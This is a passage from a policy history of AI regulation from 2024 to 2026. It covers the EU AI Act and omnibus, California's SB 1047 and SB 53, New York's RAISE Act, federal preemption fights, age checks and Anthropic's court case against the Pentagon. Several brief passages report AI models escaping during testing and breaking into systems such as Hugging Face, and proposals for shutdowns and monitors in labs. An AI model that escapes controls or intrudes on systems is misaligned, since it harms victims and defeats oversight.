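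The loss over national security was probably the most serious. Governments largely decide for themselves what counts as national security, and the exemption also covers contractors, so it could put the kind of surveillance that EFF had fought in the United States entirely outside the Act. According to Hendrix's interview with Bertuzzi, the EU's treaties already leave national security to member states, but the EU's highest court interprets those treaties. Because this exemption is in the Act itself, national courts can apply it on their own.

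The critical essay *AI Safety* (2024) blames enthusiasm for AI safety for changing the Act's priorities. In the 2021 draft, "safety" usually meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. A press release on the 2023 deal referred to ensuring that AI "is safe", which the essay treats as a sign that concern had shifted from the safety of people to the safety of machines. A press release is weak evidence for this shift, and the final law contained more bans than the 2021 draft.

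The complaint fits the more detailed rules better. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for developers of such models. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control, once a subject for mailing lists, had become part of ordinary compliance work in Europe. Signatories must also consider threats to fundamental rights, which are not among the four.

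*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* calls these duties a significant shift towards acting before harm occurs, though it questions how well officials can enforce them. AI risk researchers and digital rights groups both wanted this kind of regulation, but digital rights groups also wanted some uses banned.

### SB 1047 in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to:

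- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a redacted copy
- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and protect employees who reported dangers.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the electricity grid that the model had made possible. The state attorney general could sue developers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million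 for later ones.

In California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and organise support. SB 1047 had three:

- the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety
- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power
- Encode Justice, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing a plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring software.

Encode Justice therefore worked on a civil liberties campaign before it turned to frontier AI, which few other AI safety groups had done. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

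OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Opponents said it would drive research out of the state and hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which particularly worried those who released open-weight models. Mozilla raised the same concern in a letter with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both publish open models.

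EFF and the ACLU's California affiliates do not seem to have campaigned publicly for or against SB 1047, though this does not show whether they supported or opposed it. The bill had no rules on police surveillance, discrimination or personal data, so it may have been a low priority among the hundreds of technology bills in Sacramento. It also regulated models by their size, while EFF preferred to regulate particular uses.

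The bill did include a form of customer identification. Companies that rented customers enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to keep records of those customers' access, including internet addresses, for seven years. This might have been expected to interest privacy lawyers, since digital rights groups have often opposed similar record-keeping by telephone and internet companies.

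Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto to intense lobbying by technology companies. That lobbying did take place, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced him.

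Newsom's complaint about decisions and sensitive data resembles the European rights groups' case for regulating uses. The EU AI Act covered both uses and models because the Parliament was already regulating uses, and rights groups and AI risk groups both wanted duties for models. SB 1047 dealt only with models, so its supporters had no provisions to offer people whose main worry was a police database or a hiring program.

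### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the bill. Bores is a former Palantir employee who says he left over the company's work for ICE. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's new law, and the amendments removed the ban.

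| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown ability | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
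| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must publish its plan, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger. For the $200 million model, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million. Companies with billions in revenue can easily afford that, so the law depends mainly on publicity and whistleblowers.

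The bills' backers changed less than their contents. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 together with the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group. None of the three was primarily a digital rights organisation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of it but asked for a national law.

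Other parts of the industry kept fighting regulation. Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives, raised $125 million with its affiliates between August and December 2025, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*. One of its first targets was Bores, who was running for Congress.

### The digital omnibus and the laws in December 2026

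The EU came under pressure to delay the AI Act soon after passing it. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. In July 2025, 43 organisations replied in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards, because they dominated the committees writing them. EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International signed the letter. The Future Society also signed, but the Future of Life Institute did not.

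The signatories also regretted that the Commission had withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute had worked on liability in Brussels too, so the withdrawal was a setback for both communities.

That November the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the AI Act and EU privacy and data laws. Shortly before, 127 organisations had warned that it could become the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, they objected that companies would be able to decide in secret that their AI tools were not high-risk and so escape the rules. The groups included unions, environmental campaigns and most of the European digital rights movement, but neither the Future of Life Institute nor The Future Society.

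Rights groups continued the campaign in 2026. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) asked lawmakers to restore the Act's transparency requirements in full. After the Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May, Amnesty International and eight other rights organisations called on them to reject it. The consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the deal, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

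The appeals failed, and the changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Negotiations on the changes to privacy law continued. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, rules for high-risk uses such as policing, border control, education and hiring will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI safety components in regulated products in August 2028.

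The deal also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepted that this harm was serious but said the ban should not distract from the delays and loopholes, or from emotion recognition that authorities may still use on migrants.

The two communities therefore did not oppose the omnibus together in any sustained way, although The Future Society joined the first protest. Risk groups may have lobbied separately. They also had less to lose, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It did postpone the high-risk rules, including the assessments of effects on rights that EDRi and its allies had sought since 2021. The bans they won had applied since February 2025.

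In the United States, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides state laws of this kind.

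## 2025 and 2026: state AI laws, federal bills and new joint campaigns

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, seven months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Their plan threatened rules on hiring software and bail scores as well as frontier models, so digital rights groups and AI risk groups had the same opponent. Both kept opposing similar plans through 2026, and some groups from each side began signing the same letters about dangerous AI.

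When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can set a "floor", a minimum that states may add to, or a "ceiling", which stops them from going further. Suppose Congress gave AI companies 72 hours to report an accident and California required a report within 24. California could enforce its shorter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. The 2025 plan was harsher than an ordinary ceiling because it blocked state laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

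### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

House Republicans put the ban in a large tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

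The definition of an automated decision system covered any software that used statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output replaced or materially influenced a person's decision. It would have included the bail software that Encode first opposed and the hiring tools that New York City requires employers to audit. The term "AI models" covered the frontier systems that the RAISE Act was meant to regulate.

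The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. That week, Demand Progress had organised a letter against the ban from more than 100 organisations, including Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Economic Policy Institute and a union of Google employees. Forty state attorneys general from both parties sent their own letter, and 17 Republican governors later sent another. EFF, EPIC, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) opposed the ban, as did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies for AI regulation.

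Privacy and civil rights lawyers wanted to keep laws that protected people from biased or secret decisions. AI risk groups had few laws to defend yet but expected California and New York to regulate frontier models long before Congress did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast.

The Senate planned to pass the spending bill under budget rules that require only a simple majority but exclude provisions with little connection to federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition of broadband grants. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and people's likenesses,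 but withdrew her support a day later.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Preemption had more support than the count suggests, because Cruz voted with the majority once he knew he had lost. The ban's supporters started looking for another bill within months.

### Preemption after the vote

House leaders next considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. EFF wrote that it would object to preemption in that bill, a separate bill or an executive order. It argued that a broad moratorium would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

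President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* called it a win for Silicon Valley companies that had lobbied against regulation, and noted that California had passed 42 AI laws in ten years, more than any other state. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to find broadband money it could withhold from them.

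In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a bill that, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would have barred states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. It would have blocked state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, overriding the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

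This trade could have divided the two communities. States could still have regulated how people used AI, so most of the laws that digital rights groups cared about would have survived. AI risk groups would have lost their own state laws but gained stronger federal enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

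The offer had a serious flaw for both. The July text did not make the ban on state rules depend on the new federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties, perhaps because they forced companies to speak, the ban could have remained in force. In Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), sent on 29 July, the signatories asked for safeguards against AI security risks "while preserving the authority of states". They thought Congress had only a short time to act before a worse incident.

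Some senators also wanted to limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC opposed this in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, and said it was a "scary time" for anyone concerned about data security and the rapid spread of AI. Liability had already been a shared cause in Brussels.

In November, Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The same week, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. The July version of the bill might have partly blocked those measures. Obernolte did not sponsor the revised bill.

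### Encode and Demand Progress

Two of the groups in these campaigns had roots in digital rights or algorithmic justice and now also worked on frontier AI.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15. She had read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts use. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated 45 per cent of Black people as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people. California was about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with similar risk assessments. Voters rejected it. Bail companies, which the measure would have put out of business, paid for most of the opposition campaign, and Encode's volunteers were a small part of it.

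Encode applied its existing approach to regulation when it moved on to SB 1047 and SB 53. Its earlier work concerned software that scores defendants, who cannot inspect it, and the public likewise cannot inspect a frontier model before its developer starts using it. In both cases Encode asked for outside scrutiny, published information and somebody to hold responsible.

Encode's work on frontier AI also brought it into conflict with OpenAI. Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party, supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, demanding, among other things, its communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode denied that he funded it and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Most AI risk organisations, unlike digital rights groups, were not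 used to fighting large companies in court.

After SOPA, Demand Progress, which Aaron Swartz co-founded, campaigned for net neutrality and against NSA surveillance, and later against monopolies. It has also campaigned to close the data broker loophole. In 2025 it treated the ban on state AI laws largely as a way for corporations to escape the law. A group that already believes powerful companies should not write their own rules can support strict rules for frontier models without forming a view about superintelligence.

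Encode and Demand Progress helped connect the two communities because they had worked on state and federal bills, knew the other campaigners and had members or volunteers who could call legislators. Neither organisation represents the whole of either community. Peter Eckersley had connected the communities mostly through research and personal friendships, and his employer largely dropped the subject after he left. Encode and Demand Progress had made AI laws part of their ordinary work, so their involvement is less likely to depend on one person.

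### The letter of 16 September 2026

By September the break-ins had made AI safety a subject for the Senate's leaders. On 10 September LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. An Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motive. That week more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

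On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they called the dangers of the leading AI systems "catastrophic and plausibly existential". They made three main demands:

- The government should set binding, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving this to the companies.
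- Independent auditors should have to examine models before a company releases them, and also before it uses them internally.
- Federal law should be a strong floor, and states should remain free to go further.

The demand about internal use comes from the AI risk community's threat model. A model that escapes during testing can do damage before it has any customers, as happened in the summer's break-ins. A privacy law, by contrast, usually matters once a company uses a product on somebody.

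The signatories came from several kinds of organisation:

| Main field | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | The Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Digital rights and open internet | Demand Progress Action, Public Knowledge |
| Consumers and corporate power | Consumer Reports, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, The Tech Oversight Project |
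| Democracy and elections | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Other | CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control |

The individuals included Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act; Malo Bourgon of MIRI; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

Public Knowledge has worked on copyright, telecommunications and the open internet since 2001, and Common Cause has campaigned for fairer elections since 1970. Neither took much part in the arguments of 2023, so their signatures on a sentence about existential risk are better evidence of change than the Future of Life Institute's. They are also more informative than most signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, because that statement proposed no law, while the 2026 signatories were asking Congress for particular measures.

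Still, the word "plausibly" is broad enough that someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the letter, and so could Bourgon, whose institute wants a halt to superintelligence. Common Cause might have joined mainly to protect state law. The letter did not mention surveillance, discrimination or privacy, so the digital rights signatories were supporting a statement almost entirely about the existential risk community's subject.

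EFF, the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and Fight for the Future did not sign, and none of them appears to have given a public reason. They may have objected to the wording, preferred to speak for themselves or never received an invitation. Four of them had publicly opposed the 2025 ban, so their absence is not evidence that they disliked the demand about state law. Two of the five published their views on the danger the same week.

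### Fight for the Future and EFF in the same week

Fight for the Future began in 2011 and, like Demand Progress, became known for its part in the SOPA protests. It has since campaigned against face recognition and military uses of AI. On 14 September its director, Evan Greer, responded to AI executives who were talking about the dangers of their own technology and calling for a "pause".

In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer said that nobody could trust "self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe their warnings that the technology was dangerous. She called for strict regulation to hold companies responsible for the harm they had already done and to prevent more. She said unregulated AI was a threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", whether people use AI to kill each other or "AI agent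 swarms do immense harm".

Critics in 2023 had often treated the executives' warnings as advertising and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Greer shared their suspicion of the executives but not their conclusion. Her reference to swarms of agents also meant that a digital rights group was naming AI systems, as well as human adversaries, as possible sources of harm.

She added a condition that the Senate letter lacked, which was that new rules should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, and called the idea that industry leaders were best placed to write AI policy "horseshit".

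EFF was more cautious. On 17 September Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues argued that the Hugging Face break-in was preventable, or at least would have been less serious with ordinary precautions. They wanted any new legislation to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies could not take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". McKinney and Python later listed the Australian healthcare system's website among the other victims.

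The next day EFF responded to an executive order by California Governor Newsom, who wanted more independent oversight of AI and an emergency "kill switch". Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, welcomed the order as a chance for a needed public conversation. But they wrote that the most immediate problems were "not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence", and pointed to biased software already helping to make decisions about people's jobs.

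| | Senate letter | Fight for the Future | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Catastrophe, plausibly existential | Harm to people's rights, and perhaps to humanity | Break-ins and biased decisions that have already happened |
| Self-regulation | Rejects it | Rejects it | Blames companies for neglecting basic security |
| New law | Binding government standards and compulsory audits | Strict rules and accountability for past and future harm | Any new law should close gaps in existing law |
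| State laws | Keep stronger ones | Not mentioned | Keep them, in an earlier letter |
| Open source | Not mentioned | Protect it | A long-standing EFF cause |

All three positions rest on distrust of the companies. Fight for the Future came closest to the Senate letter, because it wanted preventive rules and took large-scale harm from AI agents seriously. EFF did not rule out binding law and agreed that companies had been reckless, but it wanted Congress to decide what to regulate first based on evidence of harm.

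EFF's phrase about "unreasonable risks" resembles the test for negligence in American law. Judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose isolating a test system properly costs a company $2 million, and not isolating it creates a 5 per cent chance of a break-in that does $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so the company should pay for isolation. Insurers and courts can estimate real figures because break-ins keep happening and the victims can sue.

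This method fails for the largest disasters. Nobody has a reliable probability for a permanent loss of control, and a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, let alone for extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. This is partly why AI risk groups want the government to check models beforehand. An EFF lawyer could answer that officials who regulate based on forecasts have often restricted useful technology, as they did with encryption in the 1990s.

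EFF's approach also has gaps to fill. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so a company whose model broke into one during a test may be able to argue that nobody intended it. But EFF has reason to be careful about widening that law, because prosecutors used it against Swartz, who died in 2013 while awaiting trial.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

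By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Eighteen months earlier the House had voted to ban state AI regulation without setting any federal safety rules.

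| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
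| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing system | Developer liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three bills meet the September letter's demand about state law, but FRONTIER does not meet its demand for government-set standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, goes furthest. It would cover internal use as well as release, and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require meaningful human oversight and limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would take 18 months to start.

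EFF, the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and Fight for the Future do not appear to have published positions on the three texts by 4 December. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals were a few days old by then, and FRONTIER's new version was about two weeks old. We can infer little from the groups' silence, but their earlier work suggests questions they would probably ask.

One concerns government discretion. Licensing under MONITOR would let officials decide whether a company may release a model, and Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. EFF had attacked the administration's conduct in June, when Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Unless judges can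 review each decision quickly, officials could use the power to stop dangerous models to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

EFF can also cite the Bernstein case as a precedent against licensing. The trial judge found that the government could not require a programmer to get a licence before publishing encryption code, because the requirement restrained speech in advance. MONITOR's defenders could reply that a frontier model acts in the world and that the state licenses medicines and aircraft. Courts have not settled whether a frontier model is more like published code or like those products.

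Secrecy is another likely concern. In testimony to Congress, Guariglia complained that secrecy keeps plaintiffs and independent auditors from examining training data, algorithms and surveillance uses (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). Government evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal about its models. If only the government saw the results, the evaluators might make the country safer without making the company or the agency more accountable.

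The SAFE AI draft would raise the open-source question most sharply, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so this rule might stop small developers from publishing anything powerful. That could be an advantage to an AI risk researcher, but for Fight for the Future it would be close to the outcome Greer warned about. Congress had considered a gentler measure in a House AI bill, described by Cybersecurity Dive, that would have asked the Government Accountability Office to audit the security of model weights and of open-source software.

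Passage of federal AI legislation was uncertain. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the new Congress in January. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that Guardrails Action, joined by progressive groups, had also pressured candidates, threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation.

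### Age checks and chatbots for children

The coalition against preemption includes groups that disagree strongly about how to protect children online. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which both signed the September letter, have supported laws that treat children differently from adults. EFF and Fight for the Future have fought many such laws because companies have to find out which users are children in order to comply, and this usually means checking adults too.

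The dispute spread to AI after several families said that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. That October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. EFF called the bill a surveillance mandate.

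Companies can check age in several ways:

| Method | What the user gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name, photograph, date of birth | Leaks are serious, and some adults have no document |
| Face scan | An image of the face | Errors near the age limit |
| Guess from behaviour | The content and timing of messages | Requires the company to analyse private conversations |
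| Age set on the device | An age range | A shared device may give the wrong answer |

In January 2026, OpenAI began guessing ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. This method looks the least intrusive because most users never notice it, but even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes when millions of people use it. If a chatbot had 90 million adult users and 10 million under 18, and its software classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, it would miss 500,000 children and wrongly flag 4.5 million adults. Those adults, nearly a third of everyone flagged, would have to show a document or scan their faces to get full access.

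The risk of leaks is real. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to appeal decisions about age. People who ask a chatbot about abortion, sexuality or an abusive parent also have a strong reason to stay anonymous, and EFF sees them as exactly the people privacy law should protect.

Supporters of age checks reasonably reply that a company can't switch on protections for children if it doesn't know which users are children, and that a rule that applies only when the company *knows* a user's age gives it a reason not to find out. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, has this problem. It requires every operator to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, but extra duties, such as regular reminders to take a break, apply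 only to users the operator knows are minors. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, saying it might keep teenagers from using chatbots altogether.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the dispute by protecting users of every age. A rule against chatbots encouraging suicide, for example, would also help adults, and no one would have to prove their age to benefit. This approach doesn't work for sexual conversation or for companions designed to feel like a romantic partner, which many people would allow for adults and forbid for a 13-year-old. Those cases seem to require some kind of age check, unless lawmakers leave the decision to parents.

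AI risk researchers have no settled view on rules for children's chatbots, because these chatbots have little to do with losing control of AI. But their allies care a great deal about such rules. If Congress put age verification and frontier safety in one bill, the Future of Life Institute might gain the votes of child safety advocates and lose any chance of EFF's support. States will not wait for Congress, and California's legislature passed further bills on chatbots and children's online protection before its session ended on 31 August 2026, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The signatories of the September letter wrote that child chatbot rules deserved Congress's attention, but left them out of their minimum demands.

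## 2026: Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance

In 2026 EFF, the ACLU and CDT supported the AI company Anthropic in court. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration had responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. Digital rights groups had been fighting for limits on such surveillance long before Anthropic existed. Anthropic came out of the AI risk community, and Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round.

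### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later made a version for them called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI attacks people without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under these terms without complaint. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

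That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. A promise to obey the law would not have replaced the limit on surveillance. The data broker loophole allowed the Pentagon to buy records on millions of people without a warrant, and the new clause would have let it use Claude to turn them into profiles.

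Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in e-mails to the Pentagon over the winter. Anthropic believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably. A digital rights lawyer could have made the argument about outdated law. The AI risk community usually focuses on systems that do something their operators did not want, as in the worries about unintended collection and unreliable weapons.

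Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government business, or he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

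More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had ever received this designation.

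### Two cases under two laws

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

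| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |
| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

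Lin granted the March injunction after finding that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and denied it due process. Two weeks later, the Washington judges decided that the balance of harms favored the government. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

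Both sides then asked Lin to decide the San Francisco case without a trial. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) is a diary of the 30 July hearing on whether the Pentagon had designated Anthropic to punish it for protected speech.

Lin ruled that it had. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after the military installed the model. By the summer the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

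The Pentagon's conduct also counted against it. Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security, then declared it a danger a few days later. Right after that declaration, his department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She held that they had violated the First Amendment, given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded their powers under section 3252. She also said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

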